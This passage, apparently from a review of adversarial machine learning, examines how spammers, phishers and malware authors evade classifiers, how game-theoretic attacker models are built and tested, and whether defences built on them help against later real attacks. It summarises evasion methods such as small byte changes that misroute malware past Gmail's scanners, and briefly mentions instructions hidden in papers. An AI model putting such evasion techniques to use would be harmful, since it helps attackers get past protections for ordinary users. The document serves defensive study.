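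Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, use the model to strengthen a classifier. Like Tong and colleagues, they repeatedly attack the classifier and retrain it on the disguises. They stop when their model of the attacker produces no new disguises, usually after 5 to 20 rounds. The attacker model can be any procedure that takes a classifier and an item and returns a disguised version of the item.

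In most of the experiments, the attacker was an optimiser. It starts from the original email, picks a feature at random, makes whatever change to that feature most improves the attacker's payoff, and repeats this until the improvements become negligible. It can restart from several random points to avoid getting stuck. It then keeps the altered email only if the classifier labels it legitimate.

Li and colleagues compared the optimiser with the submissions from the human experiment. People were much less effective at evading a classifier, and the researchers concluded that testing with automated attacks probably overestimates the risk of evasion by a wide margin in many settings. When they retrained a classifier on disguises from the fitted human model, it caught more of the real subjects' emails than an ordinary classifier did.

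The first result compares human subjects with an optimiser, but the two had very different information. The optimiser could calculate how every possible change would affect the classifier's score, while the subjects had 20 attempts against a filter they knew nothing about. Their poor results could come from bad choices, ignorance of the filter, or both. Separating these causes would require an experiment that told some subjects how the filter worked.

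The test of the retrained classifier is also limited, because the subjects had written their emails to get past the original filter and nobody asked them to attack the new one. (The original filter's type is unclear, since Li and colleagues describe it as a support vector machine and Ke and colleagues as naive Bayes.) The retrained classifier learned to recognise disguises like those people had already produced, which is useful, but people attacking it might have found others.

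Mechanical Turk workers also differ from spammers in ways that could bias the results in either direction. The workers earned at most $5 a task and had no reason to come back the next day. A spammer can spend months on the same problem, buy tools, and ask on a forum what works. Ke and colleagues assume that evasion is largely manual work. That fits someone rewriting a template, but the infected machines in the Storm botnet varied each message automatically.

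### Choosing with errors

A game theorist who accepts that people make mistakes doesn't have to give up payoffs. Under quantal response, an attacker is more likely to choose a move the more it pays, but she may choose any of them. In the usual form, the probability that she chooses move i is

P(i) = exp(λuᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λuⱼ),

where uᵢ is her expected payoff from move i and the sum runs over all her moves. The number λ measures how sensitive she is to differences in payoff. When λ is zero, she chooses at random. As λ grows, her behaviour approaches a best response.

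If the filter in the two-template game tosses a coin, template A is worth 5 to the spammer and template B is worth 2.5. A best responder always sends A. A spammer with λ = 0.4 sends A with probability 73%, and one with λ = 2 sends it with probability above 99%.

Against the minimax filter, which checks for A two thirds of the time, both templates earn the attacker 10/3. Quantal response therefore predicts that she sends each template half the time, whatever the value of λ. The Nash equilibrium predicts that she sends A only a third of the time, though her payoffs give her no reason to choose that proportion. Counting her messages could distinguish the two predictions.

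An operator who knew λ could do better than minimax. With λ = 0.1, the spammer is rather careless, and the operator's best choice is to check for A about 90% of the time. A then earns her 1 and B earns her 4.5, but she still sends A 41% of the time, so the operator loses about 3.05 per message instead of the 3.33 he would lose under minimax. If she is in fact a best responder, she sends only B and he loses 4.5 per message.

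The formula is simple enough to fit to data on what attackers chose, but its single parameter, λ, has to cover different reasons for those choices. Of the spammers at the start of this section, the one who didn't know how the filter worked and the one who acted out of habit would both look insensitive to payoffs. The estimate of λ for the first would stop being useful once she learned how the filter worked.

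λ also depends on the units of the payoffs. If the modeller records payoffs in cents instead of dollars, λ has to be a hundred times smaller to give the same probabilities. Even in the same units, a value estimated from people competing for $4 may not apply to a business that takes in thousands of dollars a day.

The prediction also depends on how the modeller lists the spammer's moves. Suppose template B has two wordings that earn the same amount, and the modeller lists them as separate moves. Against the minimax filter, the formula gives each of the three moves a probability of one third, so the predicted share of A drops from a half to a third even though the spammer's situation hasn't changed. A real spammer can write endless versions of the same message, so the modeller has to decide which ones count as different.

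Quantal response also assumes that mistakes are random, except that worse mistakes are less likely, but people's mistakes often have a pattern. Ke's subjects, for example, made less effort when the filter kept blocking them. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) reports experiments designed to bring out such patterns. In three rounds between July 2024 and March 2025, participants spent two days trying to break into a small business's network and steal valuable data. In two of the rounds, the researchers had planted triggers in the network meant to set off cognitive biases. The other round was a control. Breaking into a network is a different task from disguising an email, but the design lets researchers compare attackers' decisions with and without the triggers.

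### Nine thousand phishing pages

Laboratory experiments can show how people search when a researcher gives them a filter and a goal, but criminals may behave differently. At a seminar on machine learning security in July 2022, several people from industry said that "real attackers guess", and most academic work on attacks didn't seem to worry practitioners. Apruzzese and colleagues set out to check whether real attackers compute gradients.

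The gradient of a classifier's score measures how quickly the score changes as each number in the input changes. For a filter that adds up weighted features, the gradient is the list of weights, so the sender in Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg game, who moves every email directly against the filter's weights, is following a gradient. An attacker who has the classifier's internal settings can calculate the gradient directly. Otherwise she has to estimate it from many queries, or calculate it on a substitute model and hope that the attack also works on the real classifier.

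Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI systems, and found no incident they could trace to such an attack. They then obtained data from a cybersecurity company that uses deep learning to detect phishing. In July 2022 alone, about 9,000 samples fell close to the detector's decision boundary and needed experts to inspect them.

The researchers manually examined the phishing pages that had confused the detector to see why. The vast majority looked unlike anything in its training data. In a small share of the rest, they found simple tricks that phishers have used for decades. They concluded that most of the detector's failures came from "natural" changes that its developers couldn't have predicted, and they found no evidence that anyone had used gradients.

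*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023), which shares three authors with that study, explains how a detector of this kind sorts webpages. The detector compares a page's appearance with the pages of well-known brands. It labels the page as phishing if it closely resembles a brand's page without being identical to it, and lets the page through if it resembles none of them. Pages in between go into a queue for human analysts. The company gave the researchers hundreds of phishing pages from that middle range, most of them poorly made. A few were good enough to deceive most of the 126 people in a test, including IT experts. The participants didn't know that the study was about phishing.

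If the first company's detector worked in the same way, phishing pages that it confidently passed as harmless never reached the analysts' queue, so the queue would be missing pages that attackers had optimised thoroughly. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' model should turn up there more often, because each change reduces her gain and she stops just past the boundary. The absence of carefully computed pages from the queue is therefore some evidence against attackers who make the smallest possible change, but little evidence about attackers who go well beyond it.

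It is also hard to tell from a phishing page how the attacker arrived at it. A phisher may have changed the background because a calculation showed that this would work, because trial and error led her to it, or because she preferred the colour. Despite the title of their paper, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", Apruzzese and colleagues write, "Maybe real attackers do compute gradients… but we cannot prove it (yet)!" They call for research on how to recognise computed attacks after the fact.

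Phishers could be choosing their best move even if none of them has ever computed a gradient, because they can also find a good disguise by trial and error or by copying what worked for somebody else. A trick that everyone has known for twenty years may be the best response if it still gets past the detector and costs almost nothing. Apruzzese and colleagues lean towards this reading, since they expect a real attacker to take the cheapest route to her goal. Their evidence is much stronger against the elaborate knowledge and methods that the models give attackers than against the idea that attackers weigh costs and benefits.

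This defence of rational choice can be too easy, because any crude attack would look optimal if the model put a large enough penalty on spending skill or time. Researchers need to measure that penalty separately from the attacks it is meant to explain.

The 2021 evasion contest that Apruzzese and colleagues examined gives a small amount of such data. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on what they knew about phishing and webpages.

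The first team's approach was better under the contest's rules. But if a query costs a cent, the other team's extra 288 queries cost $2.88, and a phisher who could save an hour of work by using them probably should. Her strategy would count as a mistake in a model that measures effort in queries. The contest doesn't show how real phishers value their time, and two teams are a very small sample, but it shows that experts without access to gradients can find disguises in a few hundred attempts.

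### What outsiders can find out

How much attackers know depends partly on what defenders let them see. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry about what a third party could do, such as obtain the model itself, see its outputs or send it inputs.

Researchers distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker can see inside the model, from black-box attacks, in which she can only send inputs and perhaps see the results. Only 4.1% of respondents described a system open to white-box evasion by outsiders, compared with 34.6% for black-box evasion. About three quarters said third parties had no access to the model. Full knowledge of the classifier, which attackers have in both the Stackelberg models and Dalvi's spam model, is therefore uncommon in this sample.

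Black-box attackers may be able to make up for this by sending queries. The table compares how many queries respondents allowed with how many the attacks in 11 research papers needed.

| Queries open to outsiders | Share of respondents | Papers whose attack needs this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
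| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is too generous to attackers and concentrates on levels of access that are rare in practice, where attackers tend to have either full access or none. This mismatch is less serious than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows a million, and about 24% of respondents allowed more than 1,000 queries or set no limit. Grosse and colleagues also stress that all the attacks they considered are possible somewhere.

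The survey covers AI systems in general, and only 13.7% of respondents worked in cybersecurity. A spam filter has to accept mail from strangers, so its operator can't refuse all queries, but he can make the answers less useful. In the survey, 7.4% of respondents let outsiders send inputs but not see the outputs, and a spammer blocked on Facebook often can't tell which of several layers stopped her. Ke's subjects had better feedback, because they got an immediate and usually correct answer to every attempt.

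Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, found a case where the white-box assumption was realistic. Gmail uses several malware scanners, each suited to a different type of file, and a classifier called Magika helps decide which scanner gets each attachment. Google had open-sourced Magika, and Gmail was using the same version. The researchers, most of them at Google, could therefore calculate gradients on their own copy and expect the results to hold for Gmail.

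By changing 13 bytes of a malicious file, researchers got Magika to mistake the file's type in 90% of cases, which sent it to a scanner that wasn't designed for it. With Gmail's permission, and sending files only to themselves, they showed that malware could get through the whole system this way, without their having to fool the malware scanners directly. They also worked with Google's engineers on a more robust version of Magika, which Gmail has since adopted. Even a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to fool the new version 20% of the time.

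This attack is a strong counterexample to the idea that gradients are useless outside the laboratory. It also took less effort than a direct attack on the scanners, because misleading the component that sorts files was much easier than defeating the scanners behind it. But the attack isn't evidence that criminals had done the same. Nasr and colleagues say that there are very few cases of real adversaries using gradients to do harm, and they repeat the usual explanation that an easier method nearly always exists.

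Although white-box access is rare, a defender can't safely assume that his own classifier is protected from it. An ordinary decision to share software exposed Gmail's classifier, and also let outside researchers examine it. The survey's 4.1% is a better guide to how often attackers in general have full knowledge than to how much the attackers of any one system know.

### Whether AI tools bring attackers closer to a best response

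AI tools could remove some of the obstacles that kept people in these studies from finding better disguises. Nasr and colleagues point out that writing malware and computing adversarial changes to it usually take different kinds of expertise. An attacker with only the first could ask an AI system for help with the second. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thought the expensive part of an attack was engineering a tool that produces many varied attacks without an obvious common mark, not the optimisation. Software that writes code would reduce that engineering cost, and it could keep producing new versions after ten blocked emails, when a person might lose interest.

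The 2025 and 2026 attacks in the previous section give only indirect evidence about whether this is happening. The hidden romance novel and the invisible characters inside financial words were new versions of old tricks, and the academics who hid instructions in their papers seem to have copied one another. The volume of the invisible-character campaign shows that somebody automated the sending, but not that anybody searched for the best disguise.

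Like the phishing queue, these cases include only attacks that somebody detected, so they may miss disguises that an AI system had optimised well. The reports also don't establish which tools the senders used, so we can't tell whether the crude attacks came from people working without AI or from people whose AI tools gave them crude ideas.

A more direct test would repeat the email-filter experiment with an AI assistant for half of the subjects, and compare both groups with an optimiser given the same 20 attempts and feedback. This would show how much of the gap came from poor choices, and how much of that part the assistant removed.

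Better choices don't always help an attacker who is wrong about the filter. When the filter checks for A four times in five, a spammer who picks templates at random earns 3 per message on average. If she believes the filter checks for A only half the time, and a tool finds the best choice given that belief, she sends only A and earns 2. To earn the full 4, she would have to notice that most of her messages weren't arriving and work out why. An AI tool could also help with that by running trials and keeping count, as long as the operator let her see the results.

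## Whether defences built on these models stop later real attacks

A spam filter can be useful even if its designer was wrong about spammers. Its operator mainly cares whether it will catch more of the spam that arrives after installation. The most direct test using existing records is to sort a collection of real email by date, train the filter on the oldest messages, and count its mistakes on the later ones. Comparing the result with that of an ordinary filter trained on the same old messages shows what the attacker model adds. Real senders wrote the later spam, so its content doesn't depend on the modeller's assumptions.

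Researchers often use simulated attacks instead. They take real spam, alter it as the model predicts an attacker would, and measure how much of it the filter still catches. Dalvi and colleagues tested their filter this way. In the two-template game, an operator could run a thousand messages generated from the spammer's equilibrium strategy through the minimax filter and measure an average loss close to 10/3. The result would be about the same whatever real spammers were doing, because the test uses none of their messages.

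Simulation is still useful for finding weaknesses. Biggio and Roli recommend it before deployment, because a defender who studies only past attacks can't prepare for one that nobody has tried. They add that a classifier that makes fewer errors than another on ordinary data may fail sooner than the other as simulated attacks get stronger.

Testing a filter on later mail is fairer, but the results are harder to interpret. Spam changes for many reasons besides evasion, such as a new product or a new sender with different habits. The senders were also reacting to the filters that providers used at the time, not to the filter under test, which existed only on the researchers' computers.

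### Training on old email and testing on new

In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer tested their Stackelberg filters on later email from four collections. In 2012, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer did the same for their Nash filters, using the same collections.

| Collection | Emails | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 169,612 | June 2007 to April 2010 | An email service provider |
| Mailing lists | 128,117 | April 1999 to May 2006 | Public mailing lists, plus spam from a spam trap |
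| Private | 108,178 | August 2005 to March 2010 | The authors' own mail, including newsletters |
| TREC 2007 | 75,496 | April to July 2007 | A public research collection |

In the 2011 experiment, the researchers set aside the 4,000 oldest emails in each collection for training. They drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from these, trained every filter on those 400, and repeated this 20 times with new draws. They divided the rest of each collection into 20 chronological blocks and tested the filters on each block. They never retrained the filters on newer mail, so in three collections the last blocks were years newer than the training examples.

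They scored the filters by F-measure, which combines the share of spam that a filter catches with the share of blocked messages that are spam. A perfect filter scores 1, and a filter that catches 90% of spam and is right about 95% of the messages it blocks scores 0.92.

The four collections had 80 blocks in total. The table shows the number of blocks in which each game-based filter did significantly better or worse than two ordinary filters (logistic regression and a support vector machine). In the remaining blocks, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

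| Filter | Year | Better / worse than logistic regression | Better / worse than support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg, logistic loss | 2011 | 57 / 5 | 69 / 6 |
| Stackelberg, linear loss | 2011 | 48 / 6 | 54 / 6 |
| Stackelberg, worst-case loss | 2011 | 29 / 0 | 50 / 8 |
| Nash, logistic loss | 2011 | 72 / 0 | 72 / 0 |
| Nash, logistic loss | 2012 | 59 / 5 | 57 / 8 |
| Nash support vector machine | 2012 | 71 / 2 | 65 / 2 |

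On real mail sent later, every game-based filter did better than each ordinary filter far more often than it did worse. This is good evidence that such a filter can help its operator. The advantage came mainly from the three collections that cover several years. On TREC 2007, which covers three months, most filters performed about equally well, and both papers suggest that this was too short a time for the mail to change much.

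The counts show how often one filter beat another, but not by how much. The 80 blocks also come from only four streams of mail, so they are far from 80 independent trials. F-measure weights missed spam and wrongly blocked email about equally, whereas a provider usually cares much more about blocked legitimate mail.

Another reason for caution is that the ranking of the two ordinary filters reversed between 2011 and 2012. In 2011, logistic regression beat the support vector machine in 44 blocks and lost in 6. In 2012, on the same four collections, the support vector machine won 40 and lost 2. Neither filter has a model of the attacker, so the reversal must come from something else in the set-up, such as how the researchers tuned the filters. Some of the game-based filters' advantage could come from the same source.

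Four hundred training emails is also very few for a mail provider. As the researchers increased the number from 50 to 3,200 on the provider's collection, the game-theoretic filters' advantage shrank. Training the Nash filters took up to 150 times as long as training ordinary ones.

### What the email results say about the attacker

The 2011 experiment also compared the game-based filters with one another. The three Stackelberg filters use the same loss for the operator, so they differ mainly in the sender they are built for. One is built for a sender who wants low scores, modelled with a logistic loss, and another for a sender who wants the operator to make mistakes. The first did better than the second in 48 blocks and worse in 9, so the more believable objective, wanting low scores, appears to have produced the better filter.

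But the sender in these games represents honest senders as well as spammers. If the sender wants the operator to make mistakes, it wants honest newsletters blocked as well as spam delivered, so it alters the newsletters to look like spam. The result may show only that honest senders don't make their own mail look like spam. The worst-case filter, which assumes this implausible sender, still beat logistic regression in 29 blocks and never lost to it, so a game-based filter can do better than an ordinary one even when its model of the sender is plainly wrong.

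The experiments also provide little evidence about how hard it is for a spammer to change a message. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate ρ, the penalty for changes, from recent mail. They trained filters on emails from the oldest 2,000 in each collection and tuned them on emails from the next 2,000, hoping that the newer ones would already contain some of the spammers' adjustments. The value of ρ made almost no difference to performance on the newer emails. They concluded that ρ is difficult to estimate without labelled mail from the period in which the filter will work, and they used fixed values in the later experiments. A filter can therefore do well in these tests without anyone having estimated the spammer's penalty from data.

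The 2012 paper also tests both filters on simulated attacks, because its authors couldn't be certain that real spammers play a Nash equilibrium. They drew new samples from the old mail and measured the filters on them, first with the samples unchanged and then after the shift that the game predicts. These are the average F-measures for logistic regression and its Nash version.

| Collection | Unchanged: ordinary | Unchanged: Nash | Simulated shift: ordinary | Simulated shift: Nash |
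|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

The Nash filter does better when the sender behaves as the model predicts, and slightly or clearly worse when the sender does nothing. On the provider's mail, it scores 0.013 higher in the first case and 0.033 lower in the second. An operator who judged by the average score would choose it only if he expected the predicted shift more than about 72% of the time.

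Neither the numbers nor the provider's later mail shows how often to expect evasion of the kind in the model. But the Nash filter did particularly well on the later mail, although it had done worse on the old mail, so the mail must have changed in a way that favoured it. The change could have been evasion of that kind, or almost any other change that an ordinary filter handles badly.

### A filter tested against a different attacker

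*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) extended the Nash game by letting both sides randomise. The operator chooses a probability distribution over filter weights, the sender chooses one over altered messages, and each minimises an expected cost. The researchers noted that real attackers might not follow the assumed objective, so they asked how the filters would perform against attackers who didn't.

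Their test attacker knows the filter exactly and makes whichever changes lower the score most, up to a fixed limit, with no penalty for changes within it. Against a spam filter that records whether each of 1,000 words is present, she adds or removes the words with the most influence on the score. The researchers raised the limit step by step from zero, where the malicious items are exactly as real attackers wrote them. At every higher limit, the attack is simulated.

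The spam test used the TREC 2007 emails, with 1,000 training emails drawn from the first 5,000 by date and about 2,000 test emails from the next 5,000. If the mail arrived at a steady rate, all 10,000 emails cover about 12 days, so the spammers had little time to adapt. The malware test used 5,993 malicious PDF files from a public collection and 5,951 harmless ones from the web, with 114 keywords as features. The simulated attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove them, since removal might break the attack. Both tests measured the share of spam or malware caught at a 1% false alarm rate.

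The randomised filter was compared with an ordinary support vector machine, the Nash support vector machine of 2012, and Invar-SVM, an older worst-case filter designed for an attacker who can modify a fixed number of features.

On real, unaltered spam, all four filters caught nearly everything and did about equally well. On real, unaltered PDF malware, the randomised filter and Invar-SVM did slightly worse than the other two. These two filters did better only under simulated attacks, where they caught clearly more spam and malware. The Nash support vector machine did no better than the ordinary one under either kind of simulated attack.

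In the 2012 experiments on later real email, the Nash support vector machine beat Invar-SVM in 57 blocks and lost in 3. The ranking reversed in 2016 under simulated attacks, which Invar-SVM withstood and the Nash filter didn't. The two sets of experiments used different features and tuning, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Still, an operator who chose between these filters by simulation could easily have picked the one that does worse on real mail.

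The test attacker was also less unfamiliar than the researchers' question suggests. They had tuned each filter's settings for the best average detection across all strengths of the simulated attack, so they tested each filter on the same kind of attack they had used to tune it.

### Newer malware

Malware suits the same kind of test because some of it has been modified to evade real detectors. *Trident* (2026) cites research that found malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services such as VirusTotal, study the results, and rework the code until nothing detects it. Newer malware therefore reflects deliberate evasion as well as other changes, such as the use of newly discovered security flaws.

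McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, trained Android malware detectors on attacks simulated by a program that learns which pieces of harmless code to insert into a malicious app. This made the detectors harder to fool with simulated attacks but gave them only minor protection against the changes in real malware over time. Retraining on some newer apps labelled by experts helped much more. When the researchers retrained the attack-trained detectors this way without further precautions, the detectors recovered their accuracy but again became easier to fool with simulated attacks.

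Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, studied a Windows malware detector that adapts to new malware using a small number of labelled recent samples. They compared it over five monthly periods with versions trained on simulated attacks. One of the attacks, MalGuise, edits working programs by rerouting function calls through added instructions that do nothing. It fooled the original detector 13% of the time.

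When the researchers trained the detector on disguised versions of recent malware, the MalGuise attack's success rate fell to 5.1%, and detection of new, unaltered malware stayed about the same. When they also used disguised versions of older malware, the success rate fell to 3.2%, but detection of unaltered malware dropped by 32–44%. Training on MalGuise did not protect against an attack that changes the feature values directly, nor did training on that attack protect against MalGuise.

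These results neither reproduce nor refute the gains on email. The modelled attackers here try to cause misclassification within fixed limits, whereas the sender in the email games weighs costs against a reward. The Windows detector had also already learned from recent samples, which leaves less for an attacker model to add. Still, the results show that resistance to simulated evasion and success against next month's malware don't always improve together.

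### Why a filter can work with the wrong attacker

Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute their results to the tighter boundary that the game produces around legitimate items, not to an accurate model of attackers. An attacker then has to imitate legitimate items closely, whatever her strategy, instead of just making her item look unlike known attacks. The tighter boundary also makes the classifier flag more legitimate items by mistake.

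Their experiments used only straight boundaries, which can't surround anything and instead move towards the legitimate items. For spam, the researchers also point to the weights, which were more even in the two filters that remained effective.

Even weights make a filter harder to evade. Suppose a spam message contains five suspicious words and a filter blocks any message that scores more than 5. One filter gives the words weights of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and another gives each word a weight of 2, so the message scores 10 with both. A spammer can get past the first filter by deleting the first word, which leaves a score of 4. To get past the second, she has to delete three words. This is true whether she wants money, attention or revenge. Even weights also help when nobody is trying to evade the filter. A new advertiser who happens not to use the first word would get past the first filter but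 not the second.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved the first section's result that worst-case training can be the same as ordinary regularisation. Ordinary training of a linear support vector machine looks for weights w and an offset b that minimise

c‖w‖ + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)).

Here yᵢ is 1 if email i is spam and −1 if it is legitimate. The sum adds up the hinge loss of each email, which is zero if the email lies far enough on the correct side of the boundary and otherwise grows linearly with how far it falls short. The term c‖w‖ is the usual regularisation penalty on large weights.

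In the worst-case version there is no such penalty. Instead, an adversary can move each training email by some amount δᵢ, as long as the distances add up to no more than c. The operator wants the weights that minimise the largest loss the adversary can cause:

minimise over w and b the maximum over δ of Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ − δᵢ) + b)), where Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c.

The two problems are equivalent because the most the adversary can add to the total loss equals the penalty in ordinary training. Moving an email by a distance d raises its loss by at most d‖w‖, so a total budget of c raises the total loss by at most c‖w‖. The adversary can reach this maximum by using the whole budget on one email that the classifier already gets wrong, because the loss on that email rises with every step. For example, if the weights have length 2 and the budget is 3, the worst case is always the ordinary loss plus 6.

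The proof requires the hinge loss and a training set that no straight boundary can separate perfectly, so that there is always a misclassified email to move. If distance is measured another way, the penalty on the weights has to use a matching measure. All the emails must also share one budget. If each of 400 emails had its own budget of c, the adversary could move them by a total of 400c, and the operator would have to prepare for a far worse attack. Xu and colleagues consider defences against separate budgets too conservative, and they cite evidence that ordinary regularisation often outperforms these defences when the disturbances are just noise.

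The adversary in this proof can cause the greatest loss by taking a spam message that has already reached the inbox and making it look even more innocent. No real spammer would do this, because it gains them nothing. If the resulting classifier does well on later spam, its success therefore can't be evidence that spammers behave as the proof assumes.

The theorem doesn't cover the email games, because their sender can change every email and incurs a separate penalty for each one. But a similar equivalence holds for the simplest of Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg games, whose solution is a support vector machine with uneven margins. Li and Shawe-Taylor published that classifier in 2003, in a paper on categorising Chinese documents. Every setting of their classifier has an equivalent game, and vice versa, so we can't tell from its performance whether the game describes spammers accurately.

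The ordinary filters in the email experiments also had a tuned penalty on large weights, so the gains were not necessarily just regularisation. In 2011, however, the researchers tuned that penalty by cross-validation on old mail, which finds the penalty that works best on more old mail. Mail from three years later may need a much stronger penalty, and the game could be an indirect way of applying one.

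The effect of sample size supports this explanation. Regularisation matters most when there are few examples, because chance patterns are hard to tell from real ones, and the games' advantage was also greatest with few examples. If the advantage came from anticipating moves that spammers hadn't made yet, training on more old mail should do little to reduce it. However, a larger sample might include rare disguises that became common later.

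The TREC 2007 result fits this explanation less well. A filter trained on four hundred examples can easily learn chance patterns in any collection, so if the games only prevented that, they should have helped on TREC 2007 too. They hardly did, although all the filters scored so high on that collection that they had little room to improve. The explanation that best fits both results is that the games make filters more tolerant of change in general, which helps when mail changes over several years. It is still unknown whether the mail changed because spammers were trying to evade filters.

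### Results that would favour realism

A realistic model should predict how spam changes, and researchers could check this on the mail they already have. For the provider's collection, the 2012 game with a logistic loss predicts that spammers will add an average of 22.5 words to each message and delete 31.2. The Nash support vector machine predicts 17.9 additions and 23.8 deletions. The game also predicts which words will change, because the sender removes words with high weights and adds words with low ones. Brückner and colleagues reported these numbers but didn't compare the predicted changes with the words that later spam gained and lost.

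Xu and colleagues propose splitting the training data in half, treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and using the size and direction of the disturbance to choose a suitable penalty. Researchers could adapt this procedure by splitting spam by date, which would show how spam actually changed. It would support the model if spam shifted away from the words that filters penalised most, and did so more than legitimate mail from the same period.

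Another useful comparison would be a filter trained against a deliberately wrong attacker. The researchers could shuffle the predicted changes among the words, so that the attacker moves each message just as far but in a senseless direction. They would also need to compare against an ordinary filter with uneven margins, tuned on newer mail. If the filter from the original game beat both on later spam, the direction of the predicted moves would have to matter. The gain would come from caution in general if the shuffled attacker gave an equally good filter.

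The gain should also be largest where attackers have the most reason to adapt. A detector with a realistic attacker model should gain more on malware whose developers tested it against similar detectors than on untested malware. A detector that merely tolerates change would gain about as much on both if both had changed by similar amounts.

All of these tests use old records, in which nobody was responding to the filter under study. To see a response, a mail provider would have to run the game-based filter on some of its domains and an equally strict ordinary filter on others, then track the spam sent to each group for several months. The model predicts that spammers will change their messages differently for the two groups, in each case to lower the spam score that the filter's weights produce. If the game-based filter still outperformed the ordinary one but the spam didn't change as predicted,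 the provider would have good reason to keep using the filter, but not to trust the model's account of spammers.

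## What a wrong attacker model costs the defender

A defender can put a limit on his losses with a poor idea of the attacker's goals, or none at all, but he needs to know those goals quite accurately to exploit them. A small change to the two-template game shows the difference.

Suppose template B is now worth 8 to the spammer instead of 5, while template A is still worth 10. The operator still loses 10 for each A that arrives and 5 for each B. He doesn't know that B's value to the spammer has changed, so he keeps checking for A two thirds of the time and for B the rest of the time. A then earns the spammer 10 × 1/3 = 3.33 per message and B earns her 8 × 2/3 = 5.33, so she sends only B. The old model wrongly predicted one A in every three messages, but the operator loses 5 × 2/3 = 3.33 per message, the same as before.

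The defender can reduce his loss if he finds out about the commission. In the Stackelberg version, the spammer learns how often he checks for A before she chooses a template. Both templates earn her the same amount when he checks for A with probability 5/9, or about 0.556. At 0.56, A earns her 4.40 and B earns her 4.48, so she still sends B, and his loss falls to 5 × 0.56 = 2.80.

This saving depends on a gap of only 0.08 between her two payoffs. If B is worth 7.5 to her, it earns her 4.20 at that check rate, so she switches to A and the operator loses 10 × 0.44 = 4.40. An error of less than 7% in one number leaves him worse off than if he had ignored her payoffs. She would switch even if B were worth 7.8 to her.

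He can protect himself against such errors by checking for A a little more often, as the table of his losses shows.

| Probability of checking for A | B worth 8 to her | B worth 7.5 | B worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 2.80 | 4.40 | 4.40 |
| 0.59 | 2.95 | 2.95 | 4.10 |
| 2/3 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

If the defender checks at a rate of 0.59, he gives up 0.15 of the saving, and the spammer keeps sending B as long as it is worth at least 7 to her. If he checks at a rate of 2/3, his loss is the same whatever B is worth to her. At any lower rate, the extra loss if she sends A is twice the saving if she sends B. He should therefore check at a rate below 2/3 only if he is more than two-thirds sure that she will send B.

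When neither player sees the other's choice, knowing the spammer's payoffs doesn't lower the defender's equilibrium loss. In the new Nash equilibrium, he checks for A with probability 5/9 and she sends A a third of the time, so he still loses 3.33 per message. But checking for A with probability 5/9 no longer guarantees that he loses at most 3.33, because he would lose 4.44 per message if she sent only A.

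### The case for preparing for the worst

The strongest argument for the minimax defence is that the operator has to find out so little about the spammer. His limit of 3.33 holds whatever she wants, whether she has worked out her best move or copied somebody else's, and whether or not she knows how often he checks. These facts about attackers are the hardest to establish, and an operator who relies on the limit can be wrong about all of them. In this example, accurate knowledge would save him at most another 0.53 per message.

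The attacker's gain doesn't have to equal the defender's loss either. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Benjamin Roussillon and Patrick Loiseau give the example of a bank that has to reimburse its customers for fraud. The fraudster may gain only a fraction of what the bank loses, but if that fraction is the same for every kind of fraud, her best moves are the same as if she gained the full amount. The spammer would make the same choice between A and B if they were worth 1 and 0.50 to her instead of 10 and 5.

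The minimax defence does require the operator to know his own losses. If he loses 8 instead of 5 for each B he misses, checking for A two thirds of the time can lose him an average of 5.33 per message. With the right figure, he would have checked for A five ninths of the time and lost an average of at most 4.44. He also needs a complete list of the attacker's moves, since the guarantee may not hold against an unlisted template.

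Defenders can measure their own losses more easily than an attacker's gains, but modellers often invent both. In *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, a survey of 80 papers, Collins, Xu and Brown (2024) describe a small game from early research on detecting network intrusions. The defender loses 1 for raising an alarm, whether or not there is an attack, 5 for missing an attack, and nothing for staying silent when there is no attack. They object that nobody has properly justified treating a false alarm as 20% as bad as a breach.

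This game also shows that a defender can lose more by being too cautious. The minimax defence is to raise the alarm in every period, because that limits the loss to 1, and any lower alarm rate allows a larger loss. But if attacks occur in only one period out of 20, a defender who never raises the alarm loses an average of 0.25 per period. The minimax defender loses four times as much, and his staff would soon start ignoring the constant alarms.

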